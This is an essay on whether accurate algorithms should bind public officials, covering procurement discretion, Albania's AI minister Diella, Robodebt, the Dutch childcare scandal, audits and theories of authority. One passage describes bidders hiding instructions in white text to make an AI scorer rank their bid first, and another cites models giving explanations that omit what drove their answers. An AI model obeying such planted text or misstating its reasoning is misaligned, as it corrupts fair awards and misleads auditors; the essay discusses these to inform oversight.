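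*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares Italian public works contracts just above and just below the value above which open auctions were required. Below that value, officials could more easily choose which firms to invite. This discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the measured outcomes were no worse and may have been better. The repeat wins could be a sign of favouritism, but officials may also have been going back to builders who had done good work.

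Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020) looked for corruption more directly in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, using confidential data on firms and officials whom the Italian authorities had investigated. Using similar thresholds, they found that a large increase in discretion during the 2000s led to only a minimal increase in fraud. Investigators presumably miss the best-hidden cases, so the true increase may have been larger. Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2021) found in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* that when an Italian reform widened discretion, politically connected firms won a larger share of contracts and winners were less productive.

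An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, gave purchasing officers more freedom from the auditors who approved their spending. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) report in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* that the officers then paid about 9 percent less without buying lower-quality goods. The savings were larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals, and in those places supervision had been causing some of the waste it was meant to prevent.

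Whether discretion pays depends on how many officials abuse it and how badly. Suppose an honest official with discretion saves 5 percent on a contract, while a corrupt one adds 20 percent to its price. If a share $q$ of officials is corrupt, discretion saves money on average when

$$5(1-q)>20q,$$

which means when fewer than one official in five is corrupt. The share surely differs between countries, so the Italian results say little about whether Albania was wise to appoint an AI system as its minister for procurement. The calculation also leaves out the damage that corruption does to public trust, which might justify a stricter limit.

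### From bad decisions to a ban on overrides

These studies support the first half of premise 4, but they don't show that governments should take away the power to override. None of the studies of disaster relief or budgets covers officials overriding an algorithm. They show how politicians use discretion over money and information, and it is reasonable to expect some to treat a flood forecast the same way. The direct evidence on overrides, from bail judges and restaurant inspectors, points mainly to poor judgement. Evidence of poor judgement belongs under premise 3, and counting it again as evidence of corruption would overstate the case for deference.

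A ban also has to stop the abuse rather than move it elsewhere. It would work best against inconsistency, because a fixed threshold treats every town alike. It could also reduce electoral incentives if legislators set the threshold before they know which towns will flood. It would be weaker against capture, because the governor's donor could try to influence whoever sets the threshold or runs the forecasting office, much as European finance ministries skewed their growth forecasts once a rule limited their deficits.

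A fixed rule would remove good overrides along with bad ones, just as a lottery in Gujarat would have wasted what the pollution regulator knew. It can also repeat a fault that any official would notice. For example, a relief scheme might pay flooded families whenever a river gauge reads above 5 metres. If the gauge sticks at 4, the scheme will pay nobody in any flood until someone changes it. An official who has to face those families at a public meeting has a strong reason to pay them anyway. The electoral incentive that Healy and Malhotra describe would favour the right decision here, because voters reward relief.

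A record of bad decisions can equally be an argument for better institutions. After Dorian, Volz recommended a formal agreement under which NOAA would control the scientific content of severe-weather messages and the Commerce Department could comment only on policy. He also wanted a scientific integrity policy for the department itself and an agreed procedure for investigating senior political appointees. These changes would leave people in charge of the forecasts and make it harder for others to pressure them. But someone has to enforce such reforms, and the aftermath of the Dorian case is not encouraging. Anyone who proposes better institutions instead of an algorithm should have to show that the government concerned is likely to maintain them.

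### Comparing algorithms with real officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that algorithms should be compared with decisions as people actually make them, rather than with the careful, fair-minded official critics often use as the standard. In their view, government already runs on algorithms of a kind, in officials' brains and in its own procedures, and these can be harder to inspect and easier to abuse than software. Sunstein likewise compares algorithms with the bias and inconsistency of real judges and doctors.

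Boston Review (2024) makes the same criticism of *Algorithms for the People*, a book by the political theorist and British MP Josh Simons. Simons imagines a child-welfare caseworker who has empathy and knows the history of racism in the welfare system. The reviewer replies that real caseworkers have good days and bad days, unconscious biases and low pay, and that keeping the old system is as much a political choice as replacing it. The review gives no data on how much caseworkers vary, but senior and junior screeners in Allegheny County treated similar reports differently.

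Coglianese and Sunstein are right that an algorithm's worst mistake is no reason to prefer officials who make more mistakes that are just as bad. Conversable Economist would rather have the algorithm decide bail for a loved one if the judge were unknown. That condition matters because the best tenth of judges outperform the algorithm, but most defendants don't know who their judge will be.

Governments should also judge the algorithm by how it performs in use. Sunstein describes a competition in which 160 teams received detailed records on thousands of children in the United States from birth to age 9 and tried to predict how their lives would look at 15. None predicted well, and for some outcomes, such as whether the main carer had lost a job, the best models were only slightly better than guessing. If an agency used a model like that, taking away its officials' power to override it would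 barely improve accuracy, however flawed the officials were.

The comparison should include three options: the governor decides alone, the model's threshold binds her, or she sees the forecast and must publish her reasons if she rejects it. Whether to ban overrides depends on how the last two compare, and a study of officials working without an algorithm doesn't test either.

A state could collect some of the evidence before changing anyone's powers. It could run the flood model alongside its existing procedures for a few years and record the model's recommendations, officials' decisions and any flooding that followed. Evacuations are too rare for such a test, but road closures and temporary barriers are common enough, at least if several counties pool their records. An auditor could also check whether officials departed from the model more often in places where a donor owned property.

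## Failure and capture of algorithms

Suppose the state requires the governor to order evacuations strictly by the flood model's threshold. The donor who wants his riverside hotels to stay open then gains nothing by calling her. Whether the algorithm is less open to capture and corruption than she is (the second half of premise 4) depends on whom he could call instead and whether anyone would notice.

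### Where an interest can enter

People make choices about a public algorithm from the day they decide what it should predict until the day they replace it, and a donor could try to influence any of those choices.

| Stage | What the donor might want | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Count only water above one metre as a flood | Reading the definition |
| Training data | Leave out two bad years because of a doubtful gauge | Retraining the model with those years included |
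| Threshold | Evacuate at 15 percent instead of 10 | Reading the rule |
| Contract | Hire a friendly supplier and keep its test results secret | Bids, ownership records and the contract |
| Updates | Release a version that gives lower probabilities near the hotels | Running both versions on the same past days |
| Inputs | Report low readings from a gauge on hotel land | Comparing the gauge with its neighbours |

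A badly chosen prediction target can cause unintended harm. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict medical costs instead of illness. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those picked from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The software predicted costs well, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have passed it.

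A dishonest update is probably the hardest change to detect from results alone. Suppose a new version lowers the forecast by 4 percentage points in the hotels' district and leaves the state's other 39 districts unchanged. A forecast of 12 percent becomes 8, which is below the threshold, and nobody evacuates. The statewide average falls by only 0.1 points, too little for a routine calibration check to detect. Even an auditor who checked only that district would need several hundred such forecasts to tell 8 percent from 12. But if she has both versions, she can run them on last year's data and find the drop in an afternoon.

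People outside government can also shape the inputs. If a procurement system gives 60 points for price and 40 for fast delivery, and every firm knows it, some will promise two-day delivery whether or not they can manage it. If the system processes text, a bidder can hide an instruction in the bid to rank it first, for example in white letters on a white page. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding similar hidden instructions in 17 research papers, aimed at reviewers who used AI tools. Keeping the scoring secret would make gaming harder, but it would also prevent honest critics from finding faults. A government can instead check promises against delivery records and fine firms that break them.

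### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put an AI system called Diella in his cabinet and gave it the job of cleaning up public procurement. His reasoning was close to premise 4. He said Diella has no cousins, so it can't favour them, Nicole Anliker reported in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. But he also called it his daughter and "very loyal to her father", and a judge of government tenders shouldn't be loyal to the prime minister.

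Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services, and this is still its main job. It had handled more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents by November 2026, according to government figures in 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. This may well have reduced petty bribery. Citizens used to pay bribes for documents and appointments they can now get online, according to Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

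Diella's role in tenders is still mostly a plan. In September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). There is no public sign that Diella has awarded a contract, so it has no record to compare with the officials' record.

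The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI also led the working group that approved the terms for using AI in procurement, according to the European Movement in Albania. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). The prosecutors have since investigated 19 AKSHI procurements with a combined ceiling of about €59 million (Tirana Times, *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus*, 2026).

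Prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. But prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August 2026, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In mid-November the former director was still reporting to prosecutors. ABC Color found no evidence that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone captured the algorithm.

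The AKSHI tender case suggests limits to what an impartial algorithm could prevent. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, prosecutors say that officials favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria, and that businessmen intimidated rivals into withdrawing their appeals. They also suspect that kidnappers threatened to kill one entrepreneur to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen tenders. An algorithm that scored every bid impartially would still have applied the rigged criteria, and it could not have helped a man who was too frightened to complain.

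Software also cannot compare bids when there is only one. In 2025, 23.5 percent of Albanian tenders, and 29 percent of high-value ones, went to the only bidder, according to the European Commission figures in Tv Klan's *Nga privilegjet e investitorëve strategjikë te pastrimi i parave*. An algorithm might do more good by flagging such tenders for investigators than by picking winners.

The Albanian Government says that Diella will collect bidders' records from more than 40 public registries, so that officials can no longer tamper with the paperwork. That could make this kind of fraud harder, but people who can edit a registry would then be tempted to falsify the records there. A false entry about unpaid taxes, for example, could shut a firm out of every tender at once.

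On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised procurement model in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. But he has retreated from the idea of running the process entirely within Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually.

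It is still unclear who answers for a wrong award. Kayser-Bril points out in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a decree of 19 September 2025 makes Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. But according to ABC Color, the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Brojka (2026) argues in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the country's ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needs.

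### When everyone makes the same mistake

A careless or corrupt official usually affects only her own cases, while a fault in a shared system can affect everyone who depends on it. Suppose 40 counties each have an emergency manager who has a 10 percent chance of missing a flood threat, independently of the others. A storm that threatens all 40 counties then leaves an average of 4 unprepared, and almost never more than 10. Now suppose all 40 rely on one model with a 5 percent chance of missing the storm. The average falls to 2, but every county is unprepared in one storm out of 20.

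Neighbours can lend buses and shelters to 4 counties but not to 40. If harm grows with the square of the number of unprepared counties, the average harm under the managers is the variance of that number plus its squared mean,

$$40\times0.1\times0.9+4^2=19.6,$$

and under the model it is

$$0.05\times40^2=80.$$

The model makes half as many mistakes but does four times as much harm.

Real managers don't decide independently, because they rely on the same weather service and worry about similar voters, so the true gap is probably smaller. A shared fault is also easier to repair, since engineers can correct it everywhere at once. A second model gives some protection, but not if both models depend on the same frozen gauge.

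Scale also makes a shared system a more valuable target for corruption. Albania held 5,766 procurement procedures in 2025, according to Tv Klan. A hidden change to a common scoring system could tilt thousands of them, whereas a bribed official might fix a handful, so a criminal group could afford to pay far more for that change.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. The tax office knew roughly what each person had earned in a year, but benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme, known as Robodebt, divided the yearly income by 26 and used the result as the income for each fortnight unless the person supplied better evidence.

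Suppose a student earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her income averaged 500 dollars a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 100, the scheme would use that average to calculate that the government had overpaid her by 200 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It would demand 2,600 dollars that she did not owe.

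The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging annual income did not meet this requirement, but officials told Cabinet in 2015 that no new law was needed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered whether averaging was lawful. It conceded a test case in November 2019.

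When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. It had collected about 751 million of that.

The failure came from a crude rule that people had chosen and then defended after lawyers told them it was unlawful. There was no forecast to obey or override. Automation let the government apply the rule to far more people and shifted the work of finding old payslips from officials to the alleged debtors.

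### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents who had claimed a childcare allowance. According to the parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the authority treated whole groups of parents as suspects without evidence against each of them, for instance because they used the same childminding agency. It also read the law as all or nothing. If a parent received €10,000 for the year but could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share, she might have to repay the full €10,000.

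The committee also blamed ministers, the parliament that had passed such a strict law, and the administrative courts. The highest of those courts upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so families who appealed to a human judge often lost.

The authority did use an algorithm, a self-learning model that selected applications for staff to check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The model made some parents more likely to be checked, but people decided what to do next, and the harshest consequences came from how they interpreted the law.

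Both scandals count against the idea that automating a decision keeps politics out of it, though neither shows that officials were wrong to obey a forecast more accurate than their own judgement. Robodebt began as a budget savings measure, and Dutch politicians had demanded tougher action on benefit fraud. No private interest had to capture either system, because the government of the time wanted the harmful rules. Human oversight also took years to help the victims, although officials and judges could have stopped the harm sooner.

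### Dependence on the supplier

A private supplier can make a faulty system harder to correct. Houston's school district rated its teachers with a statistical formula that a company kept as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge noted that neither the teachers nor the district could verify the scores. The district would not promptly correct a mistaken score, because recalculating it could change other teachers' scores. The teachers claimed that this denied them due process, and the judge allowed that claim to go to trial.

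The more it would cost a government to switch suppliers, the more it depends on its current one. If switching to another flood model would cost a state 5 million in new equipment, training and parallel testing, the current supplier can overcharge by almost that much in total before the state is better off leaving. The supplier can use the same advantage to resist an audit.

The supplier may depend on other companies. AKSHI runs Diella but relies on Microsoft and OpenAI, so a change to their models could alter how Diella summarises bids without any action by Albanian officials. A contract can guard against this by fixing the model version and requiring notice and new tests before any update.

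### What an audit can find

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove than it is in human decisions, provided the law requires the right records. The same reasoning applies to favouritism. An auditor can run 1,000 old bids through a procurement system twice, changing only the company's name, and see whether the ranking changes. She can't test a minister this way, because he can't decide the same tender again as if he had never seen it. Similarly, if a governor says she rejected a forecast because she doubted it, nobody can test whether she would have accepted it had a donor not phoned her.

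This is the best argument for the second half of premise 4, but it applies only to systems that somebody can examine in this way. If nobody outside the agency can test an algorithm, there is little reason to think it is less open to capture than the governor.

Language models are also harder to audit than a points system. They can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to repeat each test many times. Their explanations are also weak evidence of how they reached an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. An official's stated motives can be just as misleading, but an auditor can rerun a model without the pattern to see whether its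 answer changes.

To do this she needs access to the version in use, earlier versions, the data behind each decision and complete logs. She also needs test cases the developers have never seen, since otherwise they could tune the system to pass them. Rama's offer of manual checks appears to give losing bidders much less. A bidder who reads the file can confirm that the points add up, but he can't find out whether the winner would still have won under another name.

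The evaluator also has to be independent of anyone who benefits from a good result. AKSHI could not credibly evaluate Diella, because it built the system, runs it and led the group that approved the terms. An independent evaluator can still fail by leaving out the most important question. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and criticised how it treated people, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

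Somebody needs the power to stop the system when an audit finds a serious fault. The tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt could cancel the debt in the case they were hearing, but the government kept sending the same demands to other people. An official with the power to suspend the whole scheme could have spared many people two more years of these demands.

The power to switch off a model is also worth capturing. The hotel owner would benefit if someone switched off a sound flood model and the decision went back to the governor. He would gain much less if a simpler rule took over automatically, such as evacuating when the river reaches a fixed height.

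## Who has the right to decide

Suppose the flood model is more accurate than the governor, she seldom knows better when she overrides it, and nobody can tamper with it. She might still have the right to reject its recommendation. If premise 5 is true, she does not have that right, because better outcomes are enough to justify authority.

A citizen has the right to vote for a candidate who will wreck the economy, and no court cancels the vote afterwards. Likewise, if the governor has the right to decide on evacuations, evidence that her overrides caused deaths is a reason to criticise her, vote her out or change the law, but it doesn't show that she lacked the right.

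### Raz and the accurate forecaster

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz defends his normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by obeying it than by judging for themselves.

An accurate forecaster seems to pass this test easily. Residents already have reasons to protect their families and avoid unnecessary evacuations. Suppose a resident would make the right choice in 60 of 100 flood scares on her own, but in 90 if she obeyed orders based on the model. She would then act on her reasons better by obeying than by using her own judgement, and Raz thinks she should let the orders replace it. She doesn't have to vote for the authority or consent to it.

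*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's theory of authority to AI. It distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A model with an excellent record of forecasting a river has theoretical authority about the river. To have practical authority over a resident, it also needs a decision rule that fits her reasons for acting.

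The rule may suit most people but not a frail resident, because moving frail people can kill them. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, more than 50 patients died during or soon after the hurried evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes. Suppose a frail resident has a 2 percent chance of dying if she is moved and a 5 percent chance if she stays and the river floods. Staying is safer for her unless the probability of a flood exceeds 2/5, or 40 percent. She should therefore leave on Tuesday's forecast of 70 percent but stay on a forecast of 25 percent, even though the plan's threshold is 10 percent. At 25 percent, by Raz's test, the order would have authority over her neighbours but not over her.

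Raz accepted that authority varies between people in this way. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he suggests that a government may lack authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety, or over a villager on the conservation of a river he has lived by all his life. But people who think they are exceptions are often wrong, much like officials who too readily treat a case as an exception to the forecast. The test compares obeying with judging for oneself, including judging whether one is an exception. If most residents who exempt themselves are mistaken, the order has authority over nearly all of them.

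Raz also limits the thesis to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. An algorithm might choose spouses better than people do, but most people would still want to choose their own. Whether to spend a dangerous night at home is partly this kind of choice for a competent adult who risks only her own life, but not for a parent deciding for a small child. Whether to leave a town for good, after generations there, is probably more the residents' own decision than whether to leave for two nights.

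Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's further condition that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. The condition is awkward for premise 5. If a supplier keeps its test results secret, even the most accurate model would lack authority over the residents, because they could not find out how accurate it is.

The thesis also faces an objection specific to political authority. Suppose the governor of a neighbouring state has a better model and a better record. Residents would do better by following her orders than their own governor's, yet few would say that she is entitled to give them orders. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate, and the example of the neighbouring governor shows why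 one might think so. Raz partly answers the objection by requiring that a political authority be able to coordinate people, which the neighbour cannot do because nobody would obey her. But her lack of authority then depends on residents' habits, and the objection would return if they started to obey her. Raz also examines whether political authority needs a special bond between government and governed, perhaps from consent or from belonging to the same community. If it does, a good forecasting record could not create that bond.

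### Estlund's objection

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better does not give experts the right to rule. The justification for any claim to authority must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, meaning roughly all those that are not unreasonable or otherwise morally disqualified. Claims based on expertise usually fail this test because people with qualified views disagree about who the experts are, and even about what they should be expert in.

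Estlund's objection works better against some experts than others. Reasonable people will disagree about who is morally wise, but they can look up how often a river forecast was right. A resident who has seen the record has little good reason to reject the 70 percent figure. She has much better reason to reject the 10 percent threshold, because it depends on somebody's view of how bad a needless evacuation is. The objection therefore applies mainly to the decision rule, where officials may also have legitimate value-based reasons to override.

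Estlund's theory also takes outcomes into account. A coin toss would treat every citizen equally, but he doesn't think it would give a government authority. He favours democracy because it tends to make better decisions than chance and because its justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A legislature could use the same reasoning to adopt an accurate model by an ordinary vote.

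He also allows for authority without consent in an emergency. In his example, a flight attendant starts directing passengers to help the injured after a plane crash. A passenger can't escape her authority by refusing to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. Similarly, if a bus driver is the only person who can evacuate a nursing home before a flood, he may have a duty to follow the organiser's instructions whether or not he voted for her. But the flight attendant's authority comes from the urgent task and her role in it. A better forecast might help her choose whom to treat first without entitling someone else to take over.

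The weak point in Estlund's requirement is the word "qualified". If people who distrust all computers count as qualified, their objection would block any binding use of a model. If they don't, defenders of algorithms could try to disqualify every critic in the same way. A government needs a better reason to exclude people from the debate than their disagreement with the model.

### Must citizens understand the procedure?

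Estlund's warning about rule by experts inspired a similar warning about rule by algorithms. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces the scope for both.

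Danaher defends the premise about legitimate procedures by arguing that procedures matter as well as results. If only accuracy mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this produced better evidence. But he also rejects the view that only procedure counts, since a respectful process can lead to terrible decisions. He thinks citizens need to know more than roughly what a system is for. People whom a tax algorithm selects for audit, for example, must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every line of code.

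One reply to Danaher's premise about algorithms is that developers could build systems people understand. He sees three obstacles to this. Companies and governments keep many systems secret, machine learning often produces rules that even its developers can't explain, and each new algorithm is added to a complicated mix of older ones. He thinks human review would only partly help, because citizens and courts would depend on specialists to explain the system, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant might not help much more. In the human-computer chess teams he describes, strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

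Danaher treats the loss of understanding as one drawback to weigh against the benefits of these systems, and he does not conclude that governments should scrap them. Algorithms can, for example, collect more tax or reduce bias.

Using flood forecasts that residents can't understand seems to do little harm to legitimacy. Hardly any resident understands the physics-based models that weather services have used for decades, and few people think this makes an evacuation order illegitimate. Residents do need to understand the threshold for evacuation, who chose it and how often the forecasts have been right. A person who loses home care needs to understand much more, because she may have to show that the system used false information about her. How much people need to understand for a decision to be legitimate therefore depends on what they have to do with that understanding.

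Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, draw on a theory that suggests a suitable standard: administrative decisions must serve the goals of the democratic lawmaker, and the reasons for them must fit those goals and be accessible to the public. An evacuation ordered under a published threshold can meet this standard even if nobody can explain every step of the forecast, but a benefits decision that cites only a score can't. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. It also expresses doubt that algorithms are subject to those duties in the relevant sense. This is less of a problem while officials run the algorithms, because the officials still have those duties.

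The philosopher Bartek Chomanski answers Danaher by comparing algorithms with real rulers. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases but is swayed by hunger, prejudice and the wish to please nobles. She then hires a sage who never explains her advice but makes the verdicts more accurate, and most people would welcome the sage. In his next step, the queen gradually develops an instinct for the right verdict, which she can't put into words, and becomes more accurate still. If we welcome that too, Chomanski argues, we have no good reason to object when she reaches the same accuracy by deferring to a sage who is better than she and her first sage are together.

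Chomanski adds that some of the transparency we would be giving up doesn't exist now. Studies of judges have found that their stated reasons often don't match what drives their decisions. Most voters also know little about how government makes decisions, because learning takes time and one vote rarely matters. He still objects to explanations that only a programmer can follow. He considers them little better than a public consultation held in a place only helicopters can reach, which would exclude the poor. But since citizens already understand so little of government, he concludes that the main question should be whether an algorithm improves results.

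Chomanski is right that governments shouldn't reject an algorithm for lacking transparency that officials lack too. But his argument overlooks that higher courts can review the reasons officials state. If a judge writes that she jailed a man because he had no telephone, a higher court can rule that this is a bad reason, whatever her real motive was. The sage in Chomanski's example gives no reasons for a court to review. The example also relies on trustworthy independent auditors to establish that the sage is more accurate, and the public agencies that most need such auditors often don't have them.

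### Learning what to aim for

Chomanski's queen has one clear aim, to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. König and Wenzelburger, in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (2020), argue that democratic politics usually lacks such an aim. A machine-learning system needs a measure of success before it can improve, but much of politics consists of deciding what counts as success. Citizens disagree about it, a policy's effects are hard to separate from everything else that happens, and people may later condemn a result they once wanted. Democratic procedures let them keep arguing and reverse earlier decisions.

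Suppose that in 1976 a city told its planners to minimise flood damage to property, and that it has since come to care about wetlands and about tenants who own little property. A system built to pursue the 1976 goal would get better at it every year, but its accuracy would give nobody a reason to change the goal. People also discover what they value by facing particular cases. A city might realise how much it cares about keeping elderly couples together only after an evacuation has separated them.

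König and Wenzelburger think algorithms can help governments choose the means to an agreed end, provided that the goal is fairly clear and stable and similar decisions come up often. Putting up temporary flood barriers every wet season meets both conditions, while abandoning a town to the sea meets neither. Most evacuations fall in between. Nearly everyone wants to avoid drownings, but people weigh the hardships of leaving differently, and severe floods are rare.

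This argument is a stronger objection to fixed goals than to automation. Dam operators at Lake Mendocino had to follow a manual with rules from the 1950s, and no AI was involved. A legislature can let a model trigger evacuations and still change the goal every few years. But if it also hands over the choice of goal, the model's forecasting record can't show that the choice was right.

### The case for judging by results

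The philosopher Richard Arneson defends the opposite view in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004). A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he denies that anyone has a basic right to such power. On his view, people should have it only to the extent that this produces the best results overall, and democracy is justified where it produces better results than the alternatives.

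The view is most persuasive where a majority decides what happens to a minority. Suppose a town has 600 voters on a hill and 400 beside the river, and the hill voters reject a small tax that would pay for flood barriers. If a child then drowns in a riverside street, the equality of the vote is little comfort, because the child was too young to take part.

Some legal scholars make a related case that algorithms can support democracy. They distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from following the people's will, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving the people's problems and protecting their rights. Populist leaders appeal almost entirely to the people's will and attack the courts and other institutions that protect minorities. Good predictions could let people compare these leaders' promises with the likely results. Before parliament tightened the rules on asylum, for example,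 a model might estimate how many of the people sent home under the new rules would face torture. But these scholars also want parliament to choose which issues go to an algorithm and citizens to be able to challenge its results, so they want predictions to inform democratic decisions without accuracy conferring authority.

Even Arneson's standard doesn't turn accuracy directly into authority, because it counts every result of an arrangement, including how people respond to it. Suppose a binding model makes the right call in 90 percent of flood scares but only 60 percent of residents obey it, because they never agreed to it. A governor makes the right call in 75 percent, and 80 percent obey. If obedience doesn't depend on whether the call is right, residents act on a right call

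$$0.90\times0.60=54\text{ percent}$$

of the time under the model and

$$0.75\times0.80=60\text{ percent}$$

under the governor. The model would win if as many people obeyed it as obeyed her. Capture, faults that nobody corrects and the loss of officials' skills count as results too. Arneson and Estlund therefore disagree only if the algorithm still comes out ahead after someone has counted all this.

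### The town that votes to stay

Suppose a flawless forecast predicts that water two metres deep will cover a town at noon on Thursday. The town's 2,000 adults know the forecast is flawless, and they vote by 1,200 to 800 to stay. Some want to guard their homes or animals, and others would rather face the flood than live in a shelter. If the 1,200 stay, about 2 percent of them, or 24 people, will drown, though nobody knows which ones. Moving them by force would kill 2.

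Nobody here is wrong about the facts, so the first three premises cannot help decide the case. If only deaths count, the state should remove the 1,200 and save 22 lives, but it should also ban mountaineering, which most people who favour evacuation orders would not support. Arneson could reply that controlling one's own life is one of the results that count, perhaps even a fundamental right. That is reasonable, but it makes the outcome-based view much less useful as support for premise 5. If a good outcome includes control over one's own life, the forecast's greater accuracy is not enough to show that following it would be better.

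The majority may choose to risk their own lives, but the vote gives them no right to choose this for the 800 who want to leave. If the council used the result to keep the buses away, the state should send them anyway. The vote also cannot bind the town's children or make rescuers enter deep water for people who refused to go. Residents have a weaker claim to make the decision to stay themselves the more it endangers others.

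Suppose that 900 of the 1,200 voted to stay because they wrongly thought the forecast was unreliable. Otherwise the vote would have been 1,700 to 300 for leaving. Raz's test favours an evacuation order for these 900 because it serves their own aims. His condition about deciding for oneself may still protect the other 300. The state can't easily tell the two groups apart, but it can try to reduce the number who are mistaken by showing people the model's record and sending someone they trust to their door. In practice, American officials rarely force competent adults out of their homes, even under "mandatory" orders. They often ask those who stay for the names of their next of kin, which is also a fairly good way to check that they understand the danger.

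The town, the governor and the legislature all have the same flawless forecast, so it can't settle which of them should prevail. If state law gives the power to the governor, she may order the evacuation over the town's objection. Her authority comes from that law and the elections behind it, and she would have the same authority with a worse forecast. But the forecast does affect how well she can justify her decision. If she refused to send buses for the 800, her legal power to refuse would not justify that choice to their families.

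Premise 5 is therefore false as it stands. Better outcomes are a strong and sometimes decisive reason to give an algorithm a binding role, but someone with the standing to assign that role, such as a legislature, has to do so. A supplier does not gain that standing by having an excellent model.

### Taking authority back

A legislature's consent is worth less if it can't later change its mind. Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf space, so books may sit beside kitchen knives. This saves time and reduces waste. Management is free to switch the software off, but workers then couldn't find the items to fill an order.

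In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar could happen to whole societies without any AI system seizing power. States have had to respond to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. If AI systems do more of this work, governments will have less reason to respond to them. Each replacement may look sensible on its own, and companies or countries that hold back may fall behind. Changes in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another. People may be unable to regain their influence by the time they want it back.

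The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from within. A minister who wants to cut off benefits in hostile districts needs hundreds of clerks to cooperate, and some may refuse or call a newspaper. Software that carries out the same order won't necessarily do either. The power to refuse also protects lazy and corrupt officials, so reducing it may improve ordinary services. But it is most valuable in the rare case where the government itself is the danger, and figures on speed and accuracy won't include that value.

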